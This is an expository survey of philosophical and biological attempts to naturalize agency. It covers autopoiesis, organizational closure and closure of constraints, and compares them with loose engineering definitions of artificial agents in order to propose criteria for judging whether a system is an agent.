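# Naturalizing agency: from autopoietic accounts of autonomy to criteria for judging artificial agents

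## What it means to naturalize agency, and what a criterion must do

Agency is the capacity of a system to act on its own according to goals or norms. A person crossing a road has it, and a stone rolling down a hill does not. Bacteria, thermostats, robot vacuums and language-model agents (large language models that run in a loop with tools, memory and a task) fall between the two, and researchers disagree about nearly all of them.

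The disagreement has practical consequences, because companies now sell software as "agents". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that AI research still has no widely accepted definition of the term. OpenAI applies it to "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires a language model that directs its own processes and tool use. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a survey of legal definitions, likewise found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations.

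Since the 1970s, a school of theoretical biologists and philosophers has explained the autonomy of living things by the way an organism produces and maintains itself, which they call autopoiesis. Many people would like to apply this explanation to machines, either to decide whether a given robot or program is an agent or to build one that is. They first have to naturalize agency, which means explaining it by processes the sciences recognise, without assuming a mind or designer that already has it. They also need a criterion, because a theory can explain life well without identifying anything an assessor could measure. A criterion is a test that specifies what to observe in a system and what verdict follows from those observations.

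### Notions that seem to need a mind

Accounts of agency often use the concepts of autonomy, purpose, function, norm and intentionality, and each is easiest to explain by assuming a mind.

The word autonomy comes from the Greek words for self and law. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, find that most uses of the word share a concern with self-governance, though they differ in other ways. A person governs herself by adopting rules and following them. A washing machine also follows rules, but an engineer wrote them, so they seem to come from outside the machine.

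A purpose is what something is for, or what it aims at. A corkscrew has a purpose because people want to open bottles. Biologists use the narrower notion of function for what a part or trait contributes. The heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function. When an antelope stots, or leaps stiff-legged in front of a predator, a biologist may say that the leap's function is to let the predator know it has been seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* gives this example and traces such talk to a view, common before Darwin, that living things are evidence of a conscious creator.

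Darwin made another reading possible. The natural-selection analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, holds that a trait's function explains why the trait exists or persists in a population. The explanation appeals to natural selection and not to anyone's intentions. This naturalizes function, though the result remains contested. The introduction to the anthology *Nature's Purposes* describes a dispute over whether attributing a function to the heart explains anything or only shortens a description of it.

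A norm is a standard by which a process or an action can succeed or fail. Planets have no norms, because an orbit cannot succeed or fail. A heart can beat badly, and a vacuuming robot can leave a room dirty. The robot's norm comes from its owner, who wants the room clean. Norms that users or designers supply in this way are derived. An intrinsic norm would arise from the system itself, and much of the argument about artificial agents is about whether a machine could have one.

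In philosophy, intentionality means being about something or directed at it, which covers far more than doing things on purpose. A belief about Paris and a map of Paris both have it, but the map is about Paris only because people read it as a map. Naturalizing intentionality requires finding a case of aboutness that doesn't depend on a reader.

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to model agency on human intentional action, and that this makes it difficult to give positive accounts of its more elementary forms.

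### What naturalizing demands

Arnellos, Spyrou and Darzentas (2009), in *Towards the naturalization of agency based on an interactivist account of autonomy*, use intentionality to show what would count as progress in naturalizing agency. Appealing to God or mysterious forces to explain how an agent's acts come to be directed at something in the world is not naturalistic. Positing mental states is better but still not enough, presumably because a mental state already has the directedness that needs explaining. Describing neural mechanisms that somehow reach the right state is a further step, but the account is still incomplete because this "magic" state might have nothing to do with the agent's environment. Arnellos and colleagues would next examine how the agent's ongoing existence accounts for its intentional behaviour.

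An explanation has to cover how an agent does something as well as what it does, which requires looking inside the agent. A thermostat and a human body both hold a temperature steady, but a log of their temperatures would not show what keeps either of them in existence. Attributing beliefs and desires to a system may help an observer predict what it will do, but does not by itself explain how the system works.

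Arnellos and colleagues also insist that the inquiry has no final state, because as scientists discover new mechanisms, the old explanations themselves need further explanation. For the same reason, they think a complete definition of "agent" is impossible. Agency comes in degrees, and the same system may have more of it at one time than at another.

They instead describe three nested capacities. Interactivity is the ability to perceive and act on the environment by taking the initiative. Intentionality is the ability to interact in pursuit of goals, based on beliefs and desires. Autonomy is the ability to do both using the system's own resources. They also take from the philosopher John Collier the stronger claim that the notions involved depend on one another: function requires autonomy, intentionality requires function, meaning requires intentionality, and a system needs meaning to maintain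 its autonomy.

If Collier is right, an engineer can't add intentionality to a machine that lacks autonomy. According to Arnellos and colleagues, most attempts to build artificial agents have taken this approach, treating autonomy, perception and action as separate modules of a larger system. But because the four notions in the circle explain one another, they explain nothing until at least one of them is explained in terms that don't presuppose mind. Arnellos and colleagues start with autonomy, which they trace to the organization of self-maintaining systems, and much of their account therefore depends on getting autonomy right.

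### How loose the engineering definitions are

Engineers mostly used a much less demanding definition. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of what became a standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as hands or motors. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) still starts from this definition.

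Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent excludes very little. They treat a calculator's square-root function as a simple agent, with keystrokes as its percepts and the displayed number as its action. A clock is a "degenerate" agent because it perceives nothing. They intend the definition to be this loose, since they use the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and don't mean to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

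Their agents get their norms from outside. Observers set a performance measure, such as the amount of dirt a cleaner picks up in an eight-hour shift, and the agent need not represent that measure at all. They warn that a cleaner could game this measure by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and cleaning it up. Their notion of autonomy is more demanding, since a system is autonomous only to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. If a clockmaker knew the date on which the owner would fly from California to Australia, and built in a mechanism to adjust the hands that day, the clock would behave successfully, but the intelligence would seem to belong to its designer. This notion of autonomy still only measures learning, and a system could learn everything it does in the service of a goal that somebody else chose.

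Maes's account in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* is closer to biology. She defines an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment. The agent is autonomous if it decides by itself how to relate sensor data to motor commands so that it attends to those goals successfully. The goals may include internal needs that the agent has to keep within "viability zones", much as an animal has to keep its temperature within bounds. However, the definition does not require the needs to be the agent's own, and in a 1995 version Maes describes agents as having goals or tasks "for which they are designed". Arnellos and colleagues think she ascribes autonomy to computational systems too readily.

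In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) tested about ten such definitions against a payroll program. They point out that every program is an agent in Russell and Norvig's sense if an environment is whatever provides input and receives output. They were also unsure whether Maes's definition excluded the payroll program. They define an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and whose actions affect what it senses later. The payroll program fails because its output doesn't normally affect its later input and because it runs once and then stops. A spell checker that corrects text as the user types might pass. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat and a bacterium both pass.

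Franklin had put the point more starkly in a 1995 book, quoted by Froese and colleagues, where he wrote that any such agent, human or thermostat, "has a single, overriding concern", namely what to do next. Froese and colleagues advise reading "concern" and "agenda" in such passages as rather loose metaphors. That seems fair, since a thermostat switches a heater on below a set temperature, and calling this its concern adds no information about it. Yet the phrase "its own agenda" was meant to separate agents from other things that merely respond to their surroundings.

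Listing more properties doesn't by itself solve the problem. In 1995 Wooldridge and Jennings asked for autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Arnellos and colleagues remark that a cat, a parrot and a man all fit this description, and that with some imagination a rock does too. Bent (2025) sets stricter requirements in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. A system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, show goal-directed behaviour with planning over several steps, and keep a representation of the environment between interactions. These requirements exclude basic chatbots and stateless models. But they allow a system's objectives to come from outside it, and Bent deliberately sets aside "agency" in the philosophical sense, using "agenticness" for what she grades. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) concedes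 that the AI community's conditions for agency are generally much looser than those applied to human beings.

### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

Froese and colleagues, who are artificial-life researchers, sorted accounts of autonomy by whether they concern a system's outward behaviour or its internal organization. Behavioural autonomy is the capacity to act stably and flexibly without outside help, regardless of who set the system's goals and limits. Constitutive autonomy belongs to a system whose own processes produce and maintain it as a distinct unit.

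They found several behavioural conceptions of autonomy. Some roboticists mean little more than freedom from ongoing human intervention, and Rodney Brooks meant robots that carry their power and computing on board. Franklin's usage even covers a remotely controlled Mars explorer. Others require the system to satisfy goals, which for Randall Beer may be internal or external. Another group stresses robustness, the ability to keep performing a task reliably in a real environment. The two company definitions of "agent" quoted above are also behavioural.

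The constitutive side comes from the autopoietic tradition. In 1974 Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe called man-made machines "by constitution non-autonomous", because a machine's existence as a unit does not depend on its operation. A vacuuming robot stays the same robot in a cupboard with its battery out, whereas a bacterium falls apart and stops existing if its chemistry stops for good.

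Froese and colleagues argue that the requirements for behavioural autonomy are "almost trivially fulfilled by many artificial agents and all organisms", which threatens to make the concept meaningless. Constitutive autonomy, they say, allows a more precise definition, but one that applies mainly to actual organisms and so excludes nearly everything people have built. It still leaves room for some artificial systems. Varela thought that people could in principle make autopoietic systems at will, and chemists have been working on laboratory models of cellular life since the early 1990s. In 2007, researchers disagreed about whether a computer simulation could ever qualify.

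To resolve this, they treat the two kinds of autonomy as separate dimensions, which clears up some confusion. For example, they could say that artificial agents had become more autonomous behaviourally since the early 1990s, while most research had left the constitutive dimension untouched. They acknowledge that this doesn't yet yield a test. On the behavioural dimension, authors often leave "stability" and "flexibility" undefined. One suggestion is to measure stability by the time a system takes to return to a state after a disturbance. On the constitutive dimension, it isn't settled whether autonomy comes in degrees. Varela held that there "cannot be intermediate systems", whereas the philosopher Mark Bickhard grades autonomy by how actively a system contributes to its own persistence.

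### Five demands on a usable criterion

Researchers pursuing an open-ended inquiry can wait for further discoveries, but someone assessing a robot needs a criterion they can apply now, even if they expect to revise it. The literature has no agreed standard for such a criterion, so the five demands below are based on the failures just described. They don't apply to biologists who only want to understand life.

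1. The assessor must know what to observe. "Pursues its own agenda" fails, because nobody can point an instrument at an agenda. The time a system takes to recover from a disturbance passes, although it measures stability and may have little to do with agency.
2. Different assessors must reach the same verdict on the same system.
3. The choice of material must not settle the answer. If a test requires living cells, every robot has failed before anyone looks at it. Material may still turn out to matter, but whoever thinks so should be able to name the process that one material supports and another does not.
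4. Intermediate cases need a place. A grading will do, and so will a sharp line, provided that its defender can explain why a bacterium falls on one side and a thermostat on the other.
5. A builder must learn what to change. "It is not an organism" gives an engineer nothing to do on Monday. Russell and Norvig's account of autonomy does rather well here: if a system relies too heavily on built-in knowledge, the remedy is to let it learn.

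Agreement between assessors may be the hardest of these to secure. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every verdict on agency depends on prior choices, which together form a reference frame. An assessor must decide where the system ends and its environment begins. In a learning program, the system might include a whole neural network or only its last few layers. The assessor must also choose the variables for the causal model that locates the source of an action, a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones, and the changes in behaviour that count as adaptation. Without a principle about goals, a broken thermostat stuck at 20° would count as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and a rock would count as having the goal of rolling downhill. Abel and colleagues regard these choices as arbitrary, though they describe their argument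 as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. Abel and colleagues could accept this consequence, so the objection doesn't refute them. Assessors can meet a weaker demand for objectivity by declaring their frame in advance, so that anyone who adopts it gets the same result. They would still need a reason for choosing that frame over another. An account of self-production might provide one, because if a system's own processes make and maintain its boundary, assessors have some reason to separate the system from its environment there.

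## Autopoiesis and organizational closure

In the 1960s, Humberto Maturana taught biology to medical students at the University of Chile, who kept asking him what all living things have in common. He could list features such as reproduction, heredity, growth and irritability, but he couldn't know when the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was. Beer notes in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that scientists usually answer with a list of life's material ingredients or its typical activities.

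Maturana and Francisco Varela, his student and colleague, looked instead for an arrangement of processes that every living thing shares, whatever it is made of. Maturana named it autopoiesis, from the Greek words for self and production.

### Organization and structure

Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, distinguish a system's organization from its structure. The organization is the set of relations that make the system the kind of thing it is. The structure consists of the actual parts and relations that realise the organization in a particular system. A steel bicycle and a carbon-fibre one have the same organization but different structures. Replacing a tyre changes a bicycle's structure but preserves its organization, whereas sawing the frame in half destroys the organization, so what remains is no longer a bicycle.

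A system's organization restricts its materials only indirectly, by requiring parts whose properties let them enter into the right relations. This allows for man-made living systems, though Maturana and Varela suspected that some sceptics would never accept one, because they would add a new requirement each time a system met the agreed ones.

### The definition, clause by clause

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, classified living things as autopoietic systems. The 1980 book defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. These components continuously regenerate the network that produced them through their interactions, and they also make the network a distinct unit in the space where they exist.

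Production includes transforming and breaking down components as well as making them. Because the network of these processes defines the system, even the most detailed snapshot of a cell doesn't show its autopoiesis, only where its molecules are at that moment.

In a cell, DNA helps to specify proteins, and proteins take part in making DNA, lipids and more proteins. Small molecules called metabolites affect how fast these reactions run. The relations of production last only while the reactions continue, so the components have to keep regenerating the network. Maturana and Varela class autopoietic systems as homeostatic, meaning that they hold some variable steady, as a heating system holds a temperature. The variable here is the system's own organization.

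Under the remaining clause, the system must be a distinct unit in space. A cell produces the membrane that keeps its molecules close enough together to react.

Maturana and Varela claim that autopoiesis in physical space is necessary and sufficient for life. Their definition of autopoiesis doesn't require reproduction or evolution, so a sterile mule counts as alive. It also leaves out energy, because they assume that wherever the components can exist, the energetic conditions for them hold.

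*Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry* (von Kamp, 2002) argues that Maturana and Varela explain what an organization is in general but never specify which relations make up the autopoietic organization. This leaves it unclear whether bacteria and the more complex cells of animals share one organization or have different organizations that all count as autopoietic.

### Machines that produce something else

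Maturana and Varela call a machine allopoietic, or other-producing, if its operation results in something different from itself. Their example is a car. The processes in a running car don't make its pistons or doors, which come from other processes in a factory.

Maturana and Varela draw several consequences from the difference between autopoietic and allopoietic machines. They call an autopoietic system autonomous because it subordinates every change to keeping its organization. It produces its own boundary, whereas an observer fixes the boundary of an allopoietic machine by deciding what counts as its input and output. They also say that autopoietic systems have no inputs or outputs. Sugar reaching a bacterium sets off changes inside it, but the bacterium's structure determines which changes follow. An observer who calls the sugar an input and the response an output is describing the bacterium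 from outside.

People can still describe a living thing in terms of input and output, and often should. A brewer can treat yeast as a device that turns sugar into alcohol. Varela wrote in 1979 that this kind of description and the autopoietic kind are complementary, and that the choice between them depends on what the observer needs (reproduced in Whitaker's *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, 2003). Whether something produces itself, however, does not depend on how we describe it. Yeast goes on producing itself in the brewer's vat, and redescribing a car will not make it produce its own doors.

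### The six-point key

The 1974 paper included a six-point key for deciding whether a system is autopoietic. The table below rephrases von Kamp's summary of the six points as questions and applies them to a bacterium, a salt crystal and a robot that welds car bodies on an assembly line.

| Question | Bacterium | Salt crystal | Welding robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it have an identifiable boundary? | Yes, a membrane | Yes, its faces | Yes, its casing |
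| 2. Does it consist of discrete components? | Yes, molecules | Yes, ions | Yes, motors, joints and circuits |
| 3. Is it a mechanistic system, with no special vital force? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Do the boundary's components form it by interacting and by keeping to particular neighbours? | Yes, lipids gather into a sheet | Yes, ions hold their places in the lattice | Doubtful, since workers bolted the panels on |
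| 5. Do the system's components interact to produce the boundary's components, from earlier components or from material that enters through the boundary? | Yes, enzymes help make lipids | No | No |
| 6. Do they produce all the other components in the same way? | Nearly all | No | No |

A crystal is surprisingly similar to an autopoietic system. It even grows by adding ions from the surrounding solution, but the ions attach to the outside and the crystal makes none of them. Maturana and Varela define a crystal by the spatial relations among its parts and a cell by the relations among its processes of production.

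The robot fails on production too. It would still fail if it assembled copies of itself instead of welding cars, because the copies would be separate units and its own bearings would still wear out. To pass, it would have to make its own casing, motors and circuits from raw material it took in, and keep replacing them for as long as it existed. This requirement is clear enough for engineers to work from, but it would be very hard to meet.

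The claim that a bacterium produces "nearly all" of its components is awkward, because cells also contain water and other substances that they take in ready-made. One could say that these don't count as components, since Maturana and Varela define components by their role in autopoiesis. But then an assessor must decide which network is producing itself before deciding what belongs to it, and two assessors might decide differently.

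Von Kamp finds that the key does not match the definition, because two of the key's six points concern a boundary, a word the definition never uses. He would also merge the last two points if the sixth did not allow an exception, which he considers questionable. Without some such exception, the computer model presented with the key would not pass.

### A cell in a computer

The 1974 model simulated a minimal case of autopoiesis in two dimensions. Von Kamp describes the rules of a later version, which runs on a grid. Each position holds a substrate, catalyst or link particle, or is an empty hole, and three kinds of event drive the model.

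- **Production:** a catalyst turns two substrate particles into one link and stays unchanged, or catalyst + 2 substrate → catalyst + link.
- **Bonding:** neighbouring links can bond. Each link can have at most two bonds, so links form chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
- **Decay:** a link can disintegrate at any time, and its bonds disappear with it.

Free particles move by swapping places with randomly chosen neighbours, but bonded links stay where they are. A link can absorb a substrate particle and release it on the other side, so substrate can pass through a chain but catalysts and other links can't. A closed chain with a catalyst inside is therefore a simple cell, whose membrane lets substrate in and keeps the catalyst and free links from drifting away.

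These rules make repair possible. Substrate seeps in through the membrane, and the catalyst turns it into links, which drift around inside because they can't get out. Eventually one of the membrane's links decays and leaves a gap. If a free link drifts into the gap, it can bond to the broken ends and close the ring again. If the catalyst drifts out first, nothing is left inside to make new links. The membrane therefore holds in place the catalyst that makes the links needed for its repair. *Autopoiesis and Eigenform* (Kauffman, 2023) describes the result as a cell that tends to persist although its constituents keep changing.

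In the 1990s Barry McMullin tried to rebuild the model from its published description. McMullin (1997) reported several significant discrepancies between the published algorithm and the results printed with it. McMullin and Varela (1997) then reported that the original description had omitted an interaction that the result depends on. They rediscovered it only by reading unpublished source code for an early version of the program.

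The missing rule is called chain-based bond inhibition. According to von Kamp, it prevents two links from bonding if either is next to a link that already has two bonds. Without the rule, free links inside a cell tend to bond to one another and become immobile, so they can't reach a gap in the membrane.

McMullin and Varela report that autopoietic organization emerged spontaneously in the rebuilt model and persisted, so the original demonstration survived the correction. But the published account had lacked a necessary rule for 23 years, and nothing in the definition of autopoiesis would have helped a reader notice. The definition specifies what a finished system must do, but a builder still has to find the interactions that produce such a system.

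Experts also disagree about whether the simulated cell meets the definition. None of the three kinds of event produces a catalyst, so the cell fails the sixth point of the key unless the exception covers catalysts. Von Kamp concludes that the entities in the original model system are not autopoietic, and that those in his own extended version are. McMullin and Varela had judged otherwise. All of them knew the rules of the program exactly, which no assessor of a natural system ever will, so the disagreement must come from the concept. (Whether anything inside a simulation can really be autopoietic is a further dispute.)

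### Closure without production

Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) extended the theory beyond living cells. He wanted to develop a general account of autonomy from the study of living systems. Part of the appeal, as Froese and colleagues explain, is that people also want to call some artificial and social systems autonomous, even though these have no metabolism.

The new notion was organizational closure. A system is organizationally closed if its processes form a network, depend on one another for their generation and realisation, and make the system a recognisable unit in the domain where they exist. Varela's closure thesis is that every autonomous system is organizationally closed. Autopoietic systems became a special case, in which the processes also produce the system's components. "Closed" describes only the pattern of dependence, so matter and energy can still flow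 through the system.

The nervous system shows why organizational closure was defined more broadly than autopoiesis. Each neuron's activity depends on the activity of other neurons, but neurons don't produce one another. Described this way, the network isn't autopoietic, though it may well be closed. *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) quotes a 1991 definition by Varela and Paul Bourgine, according to which the nervous system's closure produces stable patterns of sensing and moving and marks out the organism as a mobile unit.

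Autopoiesis is defined by one kind of process, the making of components. Without that restriction, an assessor has to choose which processes to consider. For example, a thermostat's switching depends on the room's temperature, which depends on the heater, which depends on the switching, so these three might count as closed. The room's being outside the thermostat is no objection, because Maturana and Varela had already remarked that a feedback loop through the environment really belongs to a larger machine that includes the environment. A defender of Varela could reply that these processes regulate one another without generating one another, because the heater would also run from a wall switch. That seems right, but it requires a standard for how strong the dependence must be. Later biologists offer a narrower standard, closure of constraints, which concerns only the structures that channel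 a system's processes.

An assessor must also specify which level of a system they are judging, because a verdict on the autonomy of one level doesn't settle the others. For example, a neuron is a living cell and produces itself. The nervous system it belongs to may be closed as a network of activity, and the whole animal may be closed as well.

The domain is the kind of space in which the processes exist and the unit is supposed to be recognisable. For a cell this is physical space, where anyone with a microscope can look for a membrane. For a company it might be a space of decisions or payments, where it is much less obvious what would count as seeing a boundary. Kauffman accepts even abstract patterns in a mathematical recursion as autopoietic, provided that they satisfy the requirements "in the eyes of an observer". Varela later tightened the wording. His 1981 definition, which Whitaker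 sets beside the 1979 one, requires the network to specify the system's boundaries and so separate it from the background. This leaves the observer less choice, but one would then have to say which interactions draw the boundary of a nervous system or a company.

These choices resemble the ones that led Abel and colleagues to call verdicts on agency frame-dependent. Self-production gave assessors a reason to separate a cell from its surroundings at the membrane. Organizational closure gives them a comparable reason only after they have chosen which processes, level and domain to consider. Someone who wants to call a company or a program autonomous can probably find a loop in it.

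Still, the choices don't make the verdict arbitrary. Once an assessor has declared them, whether the processes depend on one another is a factual question. Experiments can help answer it, for example by blocking one process to see whether the others stop.

### Are there intermediate systems?

Varela claimed that a system either is autopoietic or isn't. This fits the way he and Maturana defined organization, as the relations that make a thing what it is, so that a thing without those relations is something else. Likewise, mutual dependence doesn't form a ring if one link is missing.

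Frozen cells are a hard case for a sharp line between autopoietic and non-autopoietic systems. Laboratories freeze living cells and revive them years later. A frozen cell has almost stopped producing its own components, so on a strict reading it stops being autopoietic when frozen and becomes autopoietic again when thawed. Varela could accept this, since the cell is still either autopoietic or not at any given time. But for a theory that equates autopoiesis with life, it has the odd implication that the cell stops being alive and later comes back to life.

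The origin of life poses a further problem for the concept of autopoiesis. The biologist Stuart Kauffman studied collectively autocatalytic networks, in which some member of the network catalyses the production of each member. Von Kamp cites a suggestion by McMullin that autopoiesis is, roughly, such a network plus something that sets it apart in space. On this view, a network without a membrane would meet much of the definition. It still wouldn't be autopoietic in Varela's sense, but a historical account of how cells arose needs some way to describe systems that are part of the way there. Moreno and colleagues similarly complain that autopoiesis is an ahistorical concept with no room for the idea of becoming more autonomous.

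The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, often cited on the other side, wrote in 1996 that autonomy "is not an all-or-nothing property" and has several dimensions. In her view, an individual is more autonomous the more its behaviour comes from inner mechanisms that it generated itself, that respond to the particular situation, and that wider concerns can modify. These features mostly concern how a system behaves and controls itself, and a system could score highly on them without producing any of its own parts. Her claim about autonomy in this sense is therefore compatible with Varela's claim about autopoiesis.

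Bickhard grades autonomy by how actively a system contributes to its own persistence. This is a more direct challenge because it applies to the constitutive side, where Varela allowed no degrees. But it is hard to decide what counts as active. Moreno and colleagues discuss a candle flame, which can recover from a small puff of air as its temperature returns to a steady state and the upward flow of air resumes. They say the flame is not autonomous, because it only reacts and cannot select among possible actions. They contrast it with a cell that pumps ions across its membrane, against their natural flow, to avoid an osmotic crisis. The pumping takes work, and an internal chain of reactions manages it. On a looser reading of Bickhard, the flame might also contribute a little, since its heat helps keep it burning.

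The candle flame is also a problem for organizational closure. Its heat vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning gives off heat, so each process depends on the others for its existence. The flame is also easy to distinguish from its surroundings. The six-point key excludes it because it makes no membrane, but Varela's 1979 definition of closure does not seem to exclude it.

Moreno and colleagues object to using one circular definition for both cells and nervous systems. Chemical production and patterns of neural activity require very different structures, and they suspect the differences matter for autonomy. They would look for changes in structure that make an agent more independent of its environment, or give it more control over how the environment affects it.

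Froese and colleagues credit McMullin with the idea of a scale of autonomy that rises from negative feedback through homeostasis to autopoiesis, but they add that nobody can measure autonomy with it until its terms are defined more precisely. They also cite Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno, who hold that self-organization requires a system to generate at least one constraint on its own activity, while autonomy involves a growing number of them. This comes closer to something an assessor could count, if it is clear what a constraint is and when a system has generated one.

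## Closure of constraints and biological function

In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) define a constraint as something that affects a process without being changed by it, such as an enzyme that speeds up a reaction or a blood vessel that directs the flow of oxygen. They define closure as a kind of mutual dependence among constraints. They think the theory of autopoiesis never made clear which constituents of an organism depend on one another, or at what level of description, and so couldn't distinguish organisms from the many other cycles in nature.

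### Work and constraints

Petrol burning in an open dish gives off heat but moves nothing. In an engine, the cylinder confines the hot gas so it can expand only by pushing the piston. The chemist Peter Atkins described work as a constrained release of energy. Stuart Kauffman added that building constraints takes work, so work and constraints depend on each other. The constraints in a Carnot engine, the idealised heat engine of thermodynamics, come from outside, whereas the constrained reactions in a cell do the work of building the membranes and enzymes that constrain them.

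Kauffman called this a work–constraint cycle. Moreno and colleagues explain that it adds an account of energy to what had been an abstract circle of production. Montévil and Mossio combine it with Robert Rosen's idea that an organism produces its own efficient causes, the things that bring about a change rather than the material that undergoes it.

### What counts as a constraint

Take any process that turns A into B. For Montévil and Mossio, C is a constraint on that process, at a timescale τ, if it meets two conditions:

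1. Over τ, the process has a different result under the influence of C than without it.
2. The aspects of C that make this difference stay the same over τ.

The timescale reflects the pace of the process and may be much shorter than its total duration. A bacterium can digest lactose for hours, but the timescale for its enzyme lactase is the time needed to digest a given quantity.

Blood vessels carry oxygen close to every cell. Without them, it would only diffuse through the body. Their layout stays the same while the oxygen travels from the lungs, although it changes over longer periods as new vessels grow. An enzyme changes briefly when it binds the molecules it acts on, recovers when it releases them, and decays much later. It is therefore a constraint at the timescale of the reaction, but not at much shorter or longer ones.

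Whether something is a constraint therefore depends on which process is being studied. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, gives the example of a red blood cell. Someone studying the processes inside the cell can treat it as a stable constraint, but for someone studying circulation it is part of the flow.

The second condition also rules out any transfer of matter or energy from the constraint to the process. The heart looks like a counterexample, since it seems to give energy to the blood. Montévil and Mossio reply that the energy comes from chemical fuel that each beat consumes in the heart's muscle cells. The constraint is the heart's architecture, including its geometry, contractile fibres and electrical conduction system, which each beat leaves nearly unchanged.

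Most constraints don't make strictly impossible things possible. For example, a reaction that takes a moment with an enzyme might take centuries without it, so on the timescale of a cell it effectively wouldn't happen.

### Dependence and closure

Since enzymes decay and vessels deteriorate, something has to repair or replace them. One constraint depends on another if the second constrains a process that produces features the first needs in order to act as a constraint. For example, ribosomes build an enzyme by linking amino acids in the order that a strand of messenger RNA specifies. The process leaves the ribosomes and the RNA intact, so both constrain it, and the enzyme depends on both.

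A dependence is direct if no later process contributes to the same feature. For example, the number of enzyme molecules depends directly on the messenger RNA, but their shape depends on it only indirectly, because in complex cells other proteins act on the amino acid chain afterwards.

A set of constraints realises closure if each member depends directly on at least one other member and helps, directly or indirectly, to produce at least one other. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not divide into two closed sets, so that two unrelated organisms don't count as one system.

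The following table gives a simplified example from a bacterium, with rough timescales.

| Constraint | Process it channels | Timescale | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | A reaction that makes a membrane lipid | A fraction of a second | The ribosome, which builds it |
| Ribosome | The linking of amino acids into that enzyme | Under a minute | The membrane, which keeps in the ions that hold the ribosome together |
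| Membrane | The movement of ions while new ribosomes assemble | Minutes | The enzyme, which makes its lipids |

If we draw an arrow from each constraint to the one it helps maintain, the arrows form a triangle from enzyme to membrane to ribosome and back to enzyme. A realistic diagram would have far more arrows, because many other constraints depend on the membrane and the ribosomes.

Montévil and Mossio's diagram has five constraints. Three form a closed system, and the other two interact with it but don't belong to it. One of these helps to maintain the system but doesn't depend on it, like a rock that shelters a bacterium from the sun. The other depends on the system but doesn't help to maintain it, like an enzyme that leaks out of a cell and digests something the cell never uses.

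A constraint in the bacterium can act on a shorter or longer timescale than the one that produces it. The enzyme acts much faster than the ribosome that builds it. The membrane has to last for minutes, but each lipid-making reaction takes a fraction of a second, so the membrane persists only if the enzymes keep repeating their work. Montévil and Mossio hold that closure always includes both kinds of dependence. In a simple ring, this is because the differences between each constraint's timescale and its producer's add up to zero. If one difference is negative, another must be positive.

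### Flames, hurricanes and factories

Montévil and Mossio deny that the water cycle realises closure. Clouds and rivers turn into one another but do not constrain one another, and the ground and the sun channel the cycle from outside.

The candle flame is harder to classify. Varela's definition of closure did not seem to exclude it, and *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) also used a loose notion of closure that a flame satisfies. The 2015 definition requires at least two constraints, since each constraint in the set must depend on another.

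A candle flame doesn't have closure of constraints, which requires at least two constraints that maintain each other. The flame's heat sets up an air current that brings in oxygen and so keeps the flame burning, but only the air current counts as a constraint. The hot zone doesn't count because it loses heat to the wax. Burning replaces that heat, but Montévil and Mossio specify that something doesn't qualify as a constraint just because another process compensates for its losses.

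A critic could answer by applying their treatment of the heart to the flame. If the heart's architecture can be a constraint even though energy passes through it, perhaps the shape of the hot zone can be one too, since it hardly changes while a given bit of wax burns. The flame would then have two constraints that maintain each other, and some critics do argue that flames realise closure. A defender could point out that a heart keeps its architecture for a while after it stops beating, whereas a hot zone disappears with the hot gas. That is a real difference, but it isn't part of the definition.

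Whether a hurricane has closure in the 2015 sense also depends on how an assessor divides it into parts. Moist air flows in over a warm sea, rises near the centre and releases heat as its vapour condenses, which draws in more air. An assessor who treats the whole circulation as one pattern will find no closure, but one who counts the inflow and the rising column separately might. Mossio and Bich (2014) report in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that researchers disagree even about whether such systems constrain themselves.

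In machines, the constraints are easier to pick out, but they usually depend on something else for their upkeep. Suppose a factory uses a grinding machine to make new blades for a bakery's bread slicer. The blade constrains the slicing, and the grinder constrains the making of blades, so the blade depends on the grinder. Even taken together, the slicer and the factory don't form a closed system of constraints, because the grinder doesn't depend on the slicer.

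Slicing bread does help maintain the grinder, since the bakery pays for its blades and the factory spends the money on repairs. But many other processes come between the slicing and the repairs, and closure requires direct dependence. Montévil and Mossio treat a group of people divided into hunters and cooks in much the same way. The members depend on one another, but the food that hunters bring back goes through further processes before it maintains anyone. Montévil and Mossio therefore presume that the group isn't closed in the strict sense, though they leave a finer analysis for later.

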